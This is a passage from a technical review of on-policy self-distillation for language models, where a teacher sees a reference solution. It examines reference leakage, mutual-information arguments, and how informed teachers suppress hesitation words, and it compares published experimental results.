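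Suppose the student gives a correct step a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. A judge that is right 80% of the time then evaluates the correct step. If the judge labels it correct, the teacher gives it a probability of 0.95. If the judge labels it wrong, the teacher gives it only 0.1. The teacher's average probability for the correct step is 0.78, so training with the forward KL lowers the student's probability from 0.9 toward 0.78, even though the judge is usually right. The reverse KL also lowers it, to about 0.87.

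The harm occurs because the teacher gives the judge's verdicts too much weight. By Bayes' rule, an objection from a judge with this error rate should lower the correct step's probability only to 0.69, and approval should raise it to 0.97. The average would then be 0.92, a small improvement. So a fallible judge can still provide a useful signal, but only if the teacher roughly accounts for the judge's error rate, which nothing in SDPO's training teaches it to do.

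A consistent preference doesn't average out the way random mistakes can. If a preference judge favors confident writing, GRPO will also train the model to write confidently, because confident attempts get higher rewards. Training with an informed teacher would probably instill the habit faster, since a comment that an answer sounds unsure can lower the score of every cautious phrase in it.

The notes in Ye and colleagues' experiments offer some indirect evidence, because the model wrote them without an answer key and some were wrong. One note about Frozen Lake describes the squares marked H as walls, when they are holes that end the game. On-policy context distillation reached 26.5 percent on Frozen Lake with randomly chosen sets of notes, and 38.3 percent with the set that had done best on held-out games. In mathematics, the figures were 79.7 and 80.9 percent. Unchecked notes still improved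 on the starting model on both tasks, so useful feedback doesn't have to be perfect. But these notes contain general advice, and a false comment about a particular line may do more damage.

One safeguard, used by Liu and colleagues, is to apply the teacher's scores only to attempts with above-average outcome rewards, so that a misleading context can't reinforce a failed attempt. This requires a reliable check on the outcome, which is often missing in tasks where a developer would use a judge.

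## The objection that the student is asked to match what it cannot see

The student has to match predictions that depend on a reference solution it will never see, which is a problem even when the solution is correct. *Self-Distilled RLVR* argues that this makes OPSD's training objective ill-posed and explains why its early gains don't last. When a larger model teaches a smaller one, both read the same prompt, so their predictions differ because of their abilities, and training can reduce that difference. With a self-teacher, the predictions differ because the teacher also reads the reference solution.

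### The loss that remains

The argument treats the reference as one draw from the many valid solutions to a problem. Let *p*ᵣ be the teacher's next-token probabilities when its prompt contains reference *r*, *p̄* their average over all possible references, and *p*ₛ the student's probabilities. The student can't see *r*, so *p*ₛ has to be the same for every reference. With the forward KL, the average loss at a given prefix is

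$$\mathbb{E}_r\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, p_s) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_s) + \mathbb{E}_r\,\mathrm{KL}(p_r \,\|\, \bar p)$$

This follows from writing log(*p*ᵣ/*p*ₛ) as log(*p*ᵣ/*p̄*) + log(*p̄*/*p*ₛ). The second logarithm is the same for every reference, so averaging over references replaces the *p*ᵣ in front of it with *p̄*.

The student can reduce the first term to zero by matching the average teacher. The last term is the mutual information between the next token and the reference, and it doesn't involve the student. Hossain and colleagues also identified this quantity as the loss of the best possible student.

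Suppose there are two equally likely references and two possible tokens. With the first reference, the teacher gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and with the second it gives them 0.1 and 0.9.

| Student's probabilities | Loss with first reference | Loss with second reference | Average loss | Distance from average teacher | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |
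| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The best student splits its probability evenly, which leaves 0.37 nats of loss. A student that already does this has nothing more to learn in this case, but it can still learn when real solutions differ from what its predictions imply. If the first reference is four times as common as the second, the teacher's average probability for the first token is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the student should move from 0.5 to that value. Training can therefore still improve the student even though some of the loss can never be removed.

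The decomposition holds for the forward KL. Under the reverse KL, the best student is the normalized geometric mean of the teacher's distributions. In the example, this is again an even split, but a reverse KL of 0.51 nats remains. The geometric mean differs more from the ordinary average when the teacher nearly rules out a token with one reference. If the teacher gives a token 0.01 with one reference and 0.5 with the other, the ordinary average is 0.255, but the normalized geometric mean is about 0.09.

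### Noise, and one reference per problem

The mutual information at a fixed prefix doesn't depend on the student's weights, so the average gradient is the same as when training directly toward the average teacher. *Self-Distilled RLVR* calls this average gradient benign and attributes the harm to individual examples. When the student gives the two tokens equal probability, the first reference produces gradients of −0.4 and +0.4 on their logits, and the second produces +0.4 and −0.4. These pairs cancel on average, but each training example supplies only one pair.

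The paper therefore describes training in two phases. At first the student is far from the average teacher, so the useful pull toward it outweighs the noise from individual references, and accuracy rises. As the student gets closer, the pull weakens but the noise does not. The paper argues that this noise then accumulates until the weights encode links between problems and their references.

The gradient decomposition is correct, but the claim that the noise accumulates in this way is unproven. Ordinary language-model training has similar noise, because many words could follow a given sentence and the training text contains only one of them. The loss never reaches zero, but models don't normally collapse as a result. The paper's formula for the size of the noise also omits interactions between tokens. In the example, it gives 0.16, while the full squared deviation in the logits is 0.32. Varying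 the batch size would be a useful test, since larger batches reduce noise but leave a systematic pull unchanged.

The most questionable premise is that the reference remains uncertain once the problem is known. OPSD's training set has one reference for each problem, so the problem determines the reference and the mutual information is zero. A large enough student could match the teacher perfectly by memorizing which solution belongs to which problem. *Self-Distilled RLVR* acknowledges this but still treats the reference as uncertain, because the student can't derive it from the problem. That is reasonable for new problems, where memorized solutions don't help. On the training problems, however, the loss is reducible, and one way to reduce it is to learn the mapping from problem to reference, which the paper identifies as the cause of leakage.

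Memorization normally takes repetition, and these runs involve little of it. The main experiments use 256 problems per update from a collection of about 123,000, so 100 updates cover about a fifth of the collection. A student would have to memorize most solutions after a single exposure, and memorizing them wouldn't reduce its loss on the new problems in later updates.

### When the average teacher is a bad example

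A simpler explanation for leakage is that the student learns unwanted behavior from the average teacher. Suppose that, whichever reference it sees, the teacher assigns a 2 percent probability to mentioning "the reference solution" at a point where the untrained student would almost never do so. The average teacher then also assigns it 2 percent, and so does a student that matches the average teacher. This leakage comes from the average gradient and requires neither noise nor memorization.

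Researchers who train simulated agents had already described the underlying problem. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020), Weihs and colleagues showed that a student imitating a better-informed expert learns the expert's average action, which can be far worse than the best action given what the student knows.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses among several doors. One is locked with a fixed code, which the agent can learn by trial and error, and has a reward of 1 behind it. The others are unlocked. One of these, different each time, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the rest have a penalty of 2. The expert knows where the larger reward is and goes straight to it. The student doesn't know, so it learns from the expert to pick an unlocked door at random. With four unlocked doors, this earns an average of −1, while learning the code would have earned 1.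 The expert never needs the code, so it never demonstrates it. Similarly, a mathematics student could learn to state an answer instead of working it out.

In robotics, a teacher with extra information can work well when the student can infer that information. In *Learning quadrupedal locomotion over challenging terrain* (2020), Lee and colleagues trained a teacher in simulation with exact information about the ground. The student, which later controlled a real four-legged robot, had only the recent history of joint and body sensor readings. It could infer much about the ground from a foot slipping or landing early, so it could learn to act much as the teacher did.

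A mathematics problem usually determines its answer, so a sufficiently capable student could work out what the teacher knows, apart from the solution writer's arbitrary choices. But the student can't work out the answers to problems beyond its ability, and those are the problems where an informed teacher should be most valuable. *Self-Distilled RLVR* used training problems that a 4B reasoning model had failed in all four attempts, so its results may show the effect of this missing information at its worst.

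### Leakage during training

*Self-Distilled RLVR* tested OPSD on visual reasoning with Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Over 100 updates, the student increasingly cited information it had never seen. In one answer to a statistics question, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, and began to question its own calculation. Validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 updates and then declined. The divergence between teacher and student fell briefly and then stayed near its initial level, whereas it fell steadily with a separate teacher that had no extra information.

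The flat divergence is consistent with the theorem, but the two setups differ in more than the teacher's information. The separate teacher's weights are fixed, while the paper defines OPSD's teacher by the student's current weights, so OPSD's target moves during training. In the main comparison, OPSD also used ten times GRPO's learning rate. It still finished an average of 1.0 point above the starting model across five benchmarks, compared with 2.4 points for GRPO.

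Two variants used less of the teacher's distribution. Training only toward the teacher's most likely token produced the most leakage, and restricting the loss to the student's most likely token produced the least. The paper explains this difference by "leakage bandwidth", meaning how much of the update depends on the reference. But bandwidth alone doesn't predict how much a method leaks, because ordinary OPSD, which uses the whole vocabulary, has the widest bandwidth, yet its leakage fell between that of the two variants.

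With a frozen teacher, the divergence can keep growing instead of leveling off. In *Bootstrapped On-Policy Distillation*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with OPSD for 200 updates. The divergence rose from 0.07 at update 20 to 0.70 at update 200. Average accuracy on three competition tests rose from about 18 percent to 22.2 percent at update 140, then fell to 9.1 percent at update 200.

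The mutual information in the theorem is constant only for a fixed prefix, and a student's prefixes change as it trains. Wu, Zhou and colleagues' measurements suggest that this matters. The student's entropy soon leveled off on prefixes written by the initial model, but it kept rising on the student's own prefixes. The collapse may come from the student drifting into text where the teacher's guidance is poor. Their loss also used OPSD's cap of 0.05, so the reversed updates that clipping causes may have contributed to the collapse.

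Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DAPD*, measured leakage by counting "wrong claims", in which the student asserts an unsupported answer and builds a derivation as if it knew the answer. The measure does not depend on whether the student mentions a reference. In one geometry problem, the student got stuck and wrote "I recall that the answer is likely 36/7", which led to a wrong result.

During OPSD training, wrong claims rose from 13 to 37 per 10,000 attempts and avg@12 fell from 59.6 to 53.2 percent, averaged over five Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Leakage rose as accuracy fell, but the drop in accuracy is equivalent to more than 600 additional failed attempts per 10,000, while only 24 additional attempts contained wrong claims. Either the count captures only the most obvious leakage or most of the lost accuracy has another cause.

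### Giving both models extra context

If the difference in information causes the harm, removing that difference should help. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DOPD*, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and the stronger Qwen3-8B as the teacher. They gave the teacher, the student, or both extra context in the form of step-by-step hints. GPT-5.4 wrote the hints, which left out the detailed working and the final answer.

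When only one model received hints, the student did slightly better at first than with ordinary distillation, but its performance later declined and its entropy collapsed. When both models received hints, the student improved only slightly, and by less than it did without hints. So neither using a stronger teacher nor withholding the final answer prevents the problem.

The decline when only the student had hints doesn't fit the mutual-information argument, because a student that sees more than its teacher could in principle match it by ignoring the hints. More likely, the student learned to depend on hints that it didn't have when tested. Giving hints to both models has the same drawback, so this experiment can't show what would happen if their information matched both in training and in use.

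Yu and colleagues use the term "privilege illusion" for mistaking an advantage in information for an advantage in ability. To separate the two, they give both models the hints and compare the log-probabilities of each token. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.2 without hints and the informed teacher gives it 0.8. If the hints raise the student's probability to 0.75, most of the original difference came from information. If it stays at 0.2, the difference comes from ability.

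They then removed a fifth of the tokens from the training loss. When they removed the tokens where the informed models differed most, the student improved only about half as much as usual after 100 updates. Removing random tokens, or those where the models differed least, had almost no effect. The full method trains hardest on tokens where the informed teacher has a clear advantage over the informed student. It raised the student's average score on eight benchmarks from 39.1 to 51.4 percent, while ordinary distillation reached 43.9 and OPSD reached 42.5.

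When a model is its own teacher, this measure of the difference in ability is zero at every token, because the teacher and student have the same weights and make identical predictions when given the same context. Yet OPSD improved the student by 3.4 points, so a student can evidently learn from a teacher that has more information but no greater ability.

Wu, Wang and colleagues tried another way to match the information. The teacher still sees the reference solution, but they train a copy of the student that sees its own finished attempt, so both prompts contain a complete solution. Compared with OPSD, this reduced wrong claims late in training by 45 percent and raised average accuracy by 6.2 points. OPSD had lowered accuracy by 6.3 points, so the change roughly restored the starting level.

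Another possible explanation for the result is that the training prevented damage simply by changing the ordinary student less. The trained student had its own finished attempt in the prompt, which the model people use won't have, so training affected the ordinary student only indirectly, through their shared weights. A run of OPSD with a lower learning rate would help distinguish these explanations.

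The full DAPD method keeps the OPSD loss and adds terms that align predictions made with and without a complete solution in the prompt. It also trains on the tokens of the reference, with the student's attempt as the extra context. The table shows the change in points from the starting model for avg@12, averaged over AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25.

| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B to 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
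| OPSD | +5.2 | +1.4 | at most +0.3 |
| DAPD | +7.1 | +4.1 | +2.1 to +3.1 |

DAPD's lead is consistent across model sizes, but the experiments don't establish that matched information causes it. On the 4B model, adding the matched-information term to the other losses improved accuracy by only 0.5 points when the reference guided the student's attempt, and by 0.2 points when the guidance ran the other way. The loss weights also vary with model size, and the reported scores match those of the best settings in comparisons on these same tests. When a second, unchecked attempt by the student replaced the reference solution, the 4B model scored 65.0 percent, compared with 65.3 with the reference and 62.6 for OPSD. Most of the improvement over OPSD therefore doesn't depend on having a reference.

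### A teacher that no longer needs the reference

Bootstrapped on-policy distillation uses the reference solutions only to create a better teacher. Wu, Zhou and colleagues first trained a model with OPSD for 100 updates, froze it, and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the initial model for another 100 updates. In the second stage, both models saw only the problem. The table gives average avg@12 on the same three tests, in percent.

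| | 4B, thinking off | 8B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 8B, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 18.1 | 18.7 | 61.9 | 63.8 |
| After OPSD | 19.6 | 20.2 | 60.0 | 63.7 |
| After the second stage | 24.0 | 22.0 | 63.3 | 65.7 |

With thinking off, the student scored higher than both the initial model and its teacher. It is unclear why it beat the teacher by more than 4 points at 4B. With thinking on, the students gained 1.4 and 1.9 points over the initial models, which could be sampling noise.

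Wu, Zhou and colleagues tested the objection most directly by putting the reference solution back into the second teacher's prompt. Accuracy after the second stage fell from 23.2 to 12.2 percent at 4B and from 22.0 to 16.5 percent at 8B, below the initial model in both cases. The teacher's weights and the student's starting point were the same with and without the reference, so this is good evidence that extra context can make a teacher worse. It doesn't show that mutual information is the reason, because the first stage had trained this teacher to work without a reference and may have made it less able to use one.

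The improvement also didn't continue over further rounds. Applying OPSD again to the improved 4B model reduced its accuracy to 3.3 percent, and students that learned from the resulting model reached only 5 to 6 percent. Removing the reference from the second stage therefore helps only if the first stage has produced a good teacher.

### Training the teacher to stay within the student's reach

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) reduced the mismatch by training the teacher too. The tasks required many calls to software tools, such as planning a trip or handling a customer's order. The extra context came from a larger model's successful runs, with the larger model's reasoning removed. It contained the tool calls with their arguments, only the names of the tools, or hints that the trained model wrote after reading a successful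 run.

In their main method, π-Distill, the informed teacher writes the attempts. It receives the outcome reward minus a penalty:

$$J_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, p_s)$$

where *R* is the reward for the attempt and β sets the strength of the penalty. The teacher is thus rewarded for using the context successfully but penalized for writing text that the student would find improbable. A second objective trains the student on the teacher's attempts, and both models share the same weights. The cost is that the student no longer practices on text it wrote itself.

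They compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a version of OPSD that adds the outcome reward. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B in percent, averaged over three runs. The range for π-Distill covers training only the teacher, only the student, or both.

| | Travel planning | Retail customer service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 23.6 | 3.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27.5 | 23.9 |
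| OPSD with an outcome reward | 37.5 | 27.3 |
| π-Distill | 40.7 to 44.1 | 29.7 to 31.1 |

π-Distill generally did worse with contexts that initially moved the teacher further from the student, which supports the concern about unmatched information. OPSD showed a different pattern. The most detailed context, tool calls with arguments, worked best in three of the four combinations of Qwen3 model and task, and worst in the fourth. More hidden information is therefore not always more harmful, especially when it is useful enough to make up for the mismatch.

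Keeping the teacher too close to the student can also hurt performance. When Penaloza and colleagues trained only the teacher and gave it only tool names on the retail task, its predictions became almost identical to the student's. The teacher had learned to ignore the context, and performance fell below that of ordinary reinforcement learning.

They also noticed very large divergences on a few words that referred to the context, such as "hint", but penalizing those words made little difference to final performance. As with the wrong claims in DAPD, the visible signs of leakage seem to account for little of the change in performance. An outcome reward addresses invented answers more directly, because an unsupported answer gets no reward if it is wrong. *Self-Distilled RLVR* uses an outcome reward in its method, RLSD, where the outcome determines whether to reinforce an attempt and the teacher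 only adjusts the strength of each token's update.

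## The objection that an informed teacher trains out hesitation

Models that reason at length often write "wait" and recheck a step, or "alternatively" and try another method. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has less need to do this, so it may give such words low scores. The student would then learn to reason as if it already knew the answer, and on new problems it would commit to its first idea and check less. This damage is harder to spot than a student citing a reference solution it hasn't seen, because a confident answer looks normal.

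In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) call these expressions of doubt epistemic verbalization. They argue that self-distillation can lower accuracy in mathematics because the model loses these expressions.

### How a solution changes what the teacher favors

Kim and colleagues first measured how a model writes when it can see a solution. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, on 100 mathematics problems that it solved in 12.5% to 50% of its attempts. They counted how often it used ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check".

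The full solution in this experiment was a correct attempt, including the long deliberation before the final write-up. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

| Extra context in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Hesitation words per answer | Per 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Final write-up only | 78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
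| Answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the model wrote a seventh as much text and hesitated a third as often per token. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model hesitates less when the context is more informative, meaning that the context leaves less uncertainty about the ideal answer. Their argument shows that neither context in the middle two rows can be more informative than the full solution, but it doesn't establish which of the two is more informative.

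Putting the write-up in the prompt raised accuracy from 30 to 78 percent, but the model hesitated almost as much as before. This also complicates the objection, because it shows that a correct answer in the prompt isn't enough to suppress hesitation. The write-ups were only about 640 tokens long, so they probably left the model many steps to work out, whereas a complete line of reasoning leaves it much less to explore.

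In training, the teacher only scores text, so its own writing is indirect evidence. Kim and colleagues therefore also measured the KL divergence between student and teacher on the student's attempts. It was 1.9 times the average at "Wait" and up to 6.8 times at "Hmm". But the divergence doesn't show whether the student or the teacher gave the word a higher probability. Hesitation words also occur where the model is unusually uncertain, with average entropy about 3.5 times the overall figure, so their predictions would probably differ more there anyway.

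Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, give examples of an informed teacher penalizing hesitation. They scored attempts by Qwen3-1.7B using Qwen3-8B as the teacher, with and without the answer information. In an attempt that ended with a wrong answer, the informed teacher gave the two tokens of "But wait" scores of −1.96 and −4.97. In another attempt, which reached the right answer, it scored a "but" at −12.70, meaning it gave the word about 1/330,000 of the student's probability. Without the extra information, the teacher tended to favor such words. These are selected examples, but *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* found the same pattern with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as its own teacher. "Wait", "Maybe" and "Alternatively" scored very low, while "Given", "Assign" and "holds" scored high. The paper's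 explanation is that a word that reopens a question makes the text look less likely to go with a finished derivation, so the word scores low as evidence for the solution.

Kaur and colleagues also counted forks, positions where the teacher gives no token a probability above 25 percent and the reasoning could go in several directions. For Qwen3-4B in thinking mode, showing the teacher the full solution cut the median share of positions that were forks from about 8.3 to 3.5 percent. For an instruction-tuned model, which doesn't write a long deliberation, the share stayed near 6 percent. A teacher that has read the solution should be more certain, so a lower share isn't harmful in itself. Memory limits also restricted the full-solution measurements to the first 1,536 tokens of each attempt, half the limit for the other measurements, which makes the comparison imperfect.

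### Fine-tuning on confident answers

To test whether the change in style affects ability, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model separately on two sets of 800 correct answers. The model had written one set without help and the other with the full solution in its prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent. AMC23 is an easier competition than AIME, and MATH500 is a broad set of 500 problems.

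| | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Answers written without help | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

Training on correct answers can evidently do great harm. But the two sets of answers differ in more than hesitation. Those written with the solution averaged about 2,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for the others, so they also taught the model to stop much sooner. They may also skip steps that a model could skip only if it had seen the solution.

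An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), comes closer to isolating the effect of hesitation. It fine-tuned five models on 800 of their own correct attempts, which they generated without seeing a solution and with expressions of doubt suppressed. All five then scored lower on AIME24. Most of the drops were only a few problems, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fell from 24 correct answers to 13 (80.0 to 43.3 percent), which is hard to attribute to chance.

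### Self-distillation on thinking models

Kim and colleagues then compared SDPO with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a large set of math problems, using a frozen teacher that saw a full solution. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7 to 56.0 percent on AIME24 and from 89.3 to 91.1 percent on AMC23. SDPO lowered it by about 40 percent of its starting value on AIME24 (roughly 22 points) and by about 15 percent on AMC23. SDPO also lowered AIME24 accuracy by 12 percent for Qwen3-8B in thinking mode and 46 percent for Qwen3-1.7B, again relative to each model's starting value.

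SDPO used ten times GRPO's learning rate, a flaw that also weakens the comparison by Wang and colleagues. Here, though, a run at GRPO's rate only slowed the decline and ended with the same behavior. Moving the teacher 5 percent of the way toward the student at each update made the decline worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that the teacher also grew more confident.

The loss of hesitation went beyond the ten words. When GPT-5.4 counted all expressions of doubt, the average per answer was 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. The DeepSeek model's tone became more confident, and its average entropy also fell from 0.378 to 0.248, meaning that its probabilities were concentrated on fewer possible next tokens.

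One AIME problem illustrates the effect. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that, read as numbers, the rows add up to 999 and the columns add up to 99. After SDPO, the model correctly derived that the two digits in each column must add up to 9 and that the top row's digits must add up to 8. It then left out the condition on the top row, counted ten choices for each column and answered 1,000. Testing one grid, such as 000 above 999, would have exposed the mistake, because its columns add up to only 27. The GRPO model tested its conditions on three grids and correctly answered 45.

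Kaur and colleagues found smaller but consistent losses with OPSD. They trained five thinking models on 15,000 OpenThoughts problems with rollouts of up to 4,096 tokens, then tested them with a limit of 38,912 tokens. The table gives average percent accuracy on AIME24, AIME25 and HMMT25. The figures after training are averages over three runs.

| | Before | After OPSD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 31.3 |
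| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2 | 59.8 |

All fifteen runs ended below their starting model. Among the models' main runs, the largest average drop was 17 percent in relative terms, for Qwen3-1.7B. Only the OLMo drop is small enough to be noise. The short training rollouts can't fully explain these drops. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher and the same 4,096-token limit, Qwen3-1.7B improved from 37.2 to 39.2 percent when the teacher saw only the problem, but fell to 35.0 percent when the teacher also saw the solution. This is good evidence that showing the teacher the solution caused the harm.

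These losses seem to contradict the results of Zhao and colleagues, whose OPSD improved Qwen3-1.7B. A likely reason for the difference is that only their teacher used thinking mode, so it may have favored more deliberation than the student wrote, even though it had read the solution. When Kim and colleagues reproduced this setup, answers became longer and accuracy rose before it declined. When both the teacher and the student used thinking mode, accuracy fell from the start. Kaur and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B kept its thinking-mode accuracy when trained with thinking mode off (59.0 percent, compared with 53.2 percent when trained with it on).

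The claim that OPSD helps instruction-tuned models has less support. After training on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, two such models each gained 0.6 points on average, but that average includes Countdown. On the three mathematics competitions alone, the Qwen model's score didn't change and the OLMo model lost 0.6 points, while the thinking version of OLMo gained 1.8. The contrast is clearer in a separate experiment, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct gained 4.0 points and Qwen3-4B in thinking mode lost 5.1.

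### Whether the missing words cause the loss

Self-distillation could lower accuracy for some other reason and reduce hesitation as a side effect. Kim and colleagues tested this by penalizing the ten words during ordinary GRPO training, with no informed teacher. They set the advantage of each such word to −0.5 unless it was already lower. In the earlier example of two correct attempts out of eight, a "wait" in a correct attempt would get −0.5 instead of +1.73, and one in a wrong attempt would stay at −0.58.

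The penalty produced shorter answers and lower accuracy than normal GRPO, though the decline was smaller than with SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that it was smaller because a list of ten words misses many ways of expressing doubt. The result shows that training against these words can cause a similar decline, but not how much of SDPO's decline comes from losing them. The penalty also applies to useful steps in successful attempts, and the experiment had no comparison run that penalized other words equally often.

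Adding expressions of doubt to the informed teacher's answers doesn't restore the search that normally accompanies them, and it prevents little of the harm to the student. Kim and colleagues asked the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible. When it wrote its own answers, hesitation words rose from 4.7 to 10.1 per 1,000 tokens, more than half of the way back to the unguided level, but the answers were still only 3,098 tokens long. The student trained with this teacher did slightly better on AIME24 than with the usual prompt, but still lost much of its accuracy.

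Measurements by Kaur and colleagues support the same conclusion. OPSD shortened the average answer from 19,395 to 15,391 tokens. Backtracking words, such as "wait" and "actually", fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, and hedges, such as "maybe", from 3.79 to 3.62. Checking words fell more, from 1.63 to 1.35. The trained models therefore deliberated less in total, but backtracked and hedged almost as often per token.

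The harm also appeared mainly when the models had enough tokens to deliberate. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the OPSD models did as well as their starting models or better, but they fell behind at 32,000 tokens or more. A teacher that saw no solution and was told only to be concise had a similar effect on Qwen3-8B, improving accuracy under short limits and reducing it under long ones. A preference for brevity can therefore cause some of this harm without any privileged information.

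The evidence that the models explore fewer possibilities is weaker. Robert and Qader classify the loss of hesitation as a form of collapse, a narrowing of the reasoning paths that a model can produce. But when Kaur and colleagues gave the student sixteen attempts at each problem, it solved 61 of 90 after training with the informed 8B teacher and 62 after training with the uninformed one. It also produced a slightly larger number of distinct answers per problem with the informed teacher (6.7 against 6.0). The student trained with the informed teacher was less reliable on a single attempt, which is consistent with it checking its work less. Kaur and colleagues say that their measurements don't establish a cause.

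### Reversing the teacher's signal

If the informed teacher penalizes useful words, training away from its predictions might help. *Anti-Self-Distillation for Reasoning RL via Pointwise Mutual Information* does this as an addition to GRPO, and *Rebellious Student* (2026) also proposes reversing the teacher's signal. For a token with per-token score *u*, the new advantage is

$$A = A^{\text{GRPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\log\frac{1+e^{u}}{2}$$

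with λ set to 0.5. A token with a score of −5 gets a bonus of 0.17, and no token can get much more than that, however low its score. A token with a score of +5 gets a penalty of 1.08. The formula comes from increasing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between student and teacher instead of reducing it. Since the student could keep moving away indefinitely, the program switches the extra term off when the teacher's median entropy falls more than 7 percent below its initial level, and on again when it recovers.

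The table gives average accuracy in percent on four sets of competition problems and MinervaMath, a set of scientific and mathematical questions. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same tests. Default self-distillation here also keeps the GRPO reward but pulls the student toward the teacher.

| | Before | GRPO | Default self-distillation | Reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
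| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 47.6 | 51.3 | 45.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 57.4 | 30.6 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25.5 | 59.1 | 34.5 | 66.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.4 | 43.0 | 41.1 | 48.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 62.0 | 64.1 | 62.6 | 66.2 |

The reversed method beat GRPO on all five models, by 2.1 to 11.5 points, and reached GRPO's best average with between a half and a tenth as many updates. If the scores assigned credit well on these problems, rewarding the tokens they penalize should have hurt performance. The gains are therefore evidence against trusting the scores' direction in this setting. However, the reversed term also rewards real mistakes that the teacher catches, and it depends on the outcome reward to counteract this.

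The paper attributes most of the gain to the change of sign, but the main comparison doesn't isolate it. The default version uses the reverse KL, which has no lower limit, and some tokens score below −20. At the same weight of 0.5, those tokens would get advantages below −10 and overwhelm the GRPO reward. The reversed version caps its response to these tokens. When the researchers flipped the sign of the ordinary reverse KL, Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached only 49.5 percent, less than GRPO, so changing the sign is not enough. A run that used the capped formula to pull the student toward the teacher would show how much the sign contributes. The entropy switch also matters, since without it both smaller Qwen models collapsed by about update 90, although OLMo-3-7B-Instruct trained normally.

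The wording of the prompt may also distort the teacher's scores. The prompt shows a verified solution under the heading "Your previous attempt", followed by a verdict on the student's attempt. If the student failed, the correct solution is followed by "Your answer is incorrect." The teacher could easily apply that verdict to the solution and score the student's tokens as if the solution were wrong. Reversing the scores would then partly correct for a confusing prompt, which has nothing to do with hesitation.

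### When a model can do without hesitation

Losing hesitation isn't always harmful. SDPO improved accuracy in chemistry and tool use while making answers much shorter. GRPO also reduced the number of hesitation words with Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, and accuracy stayed roughly stable, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that the model hesitates more than it needs to. With thinking mode off, SDPO halved the length of that model's answers on AMC23 and raised accuracy from 67 to 73 percent, although accuracy on the harder AIME24 fell from 25 to 23 percent.

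Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects to task coverage, the range of problems that a model must handle. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and the test questions come from the same types. The programming experiment tested the models on their training problems. The math experiment trained them on about 14,000 distinct problems from DAPO-Math-17k and tested them on different ones. A student can learn a direct route for a familiar type of problem, but on an unfamiliar one it needs to detect when its first approach isn't working.

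They tested this by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 of the mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems while making answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. A model trained on few problems can therefore lose its hesitation and still do well, as the explanation predicts, as long as it only has to solve those problems.

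On new problems from AIME24 and MATH500, SDPO lowered scores the most when it trained on the fewest problems, which is also when it removed the most hesitation. Even after training on the full collection, it scored below the starting model. GRPO's scores rose and its answers grew longer as the number of training problems increased. Less hesitation went with worse generalization, but with a smaller training set each problem is also repeated more often, so overfitting could explain part of the pattern.

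The information richness explanation has been tested more thoroughly than the task coverage one. If it is right, a fuller solution should do more harm. Kim and colleagues found this on two models by removing the deliberation from the teacher's context, and Kaur and colleagues found it on five by comparing final answers with full solutions. The evidence for task coverage comes from one model trained on subsets of one mathematics collection. Kim and colleagues didn't vary the range of problem types in chemistry or tool use, so their explanation of the gains there is still a hypothesis.

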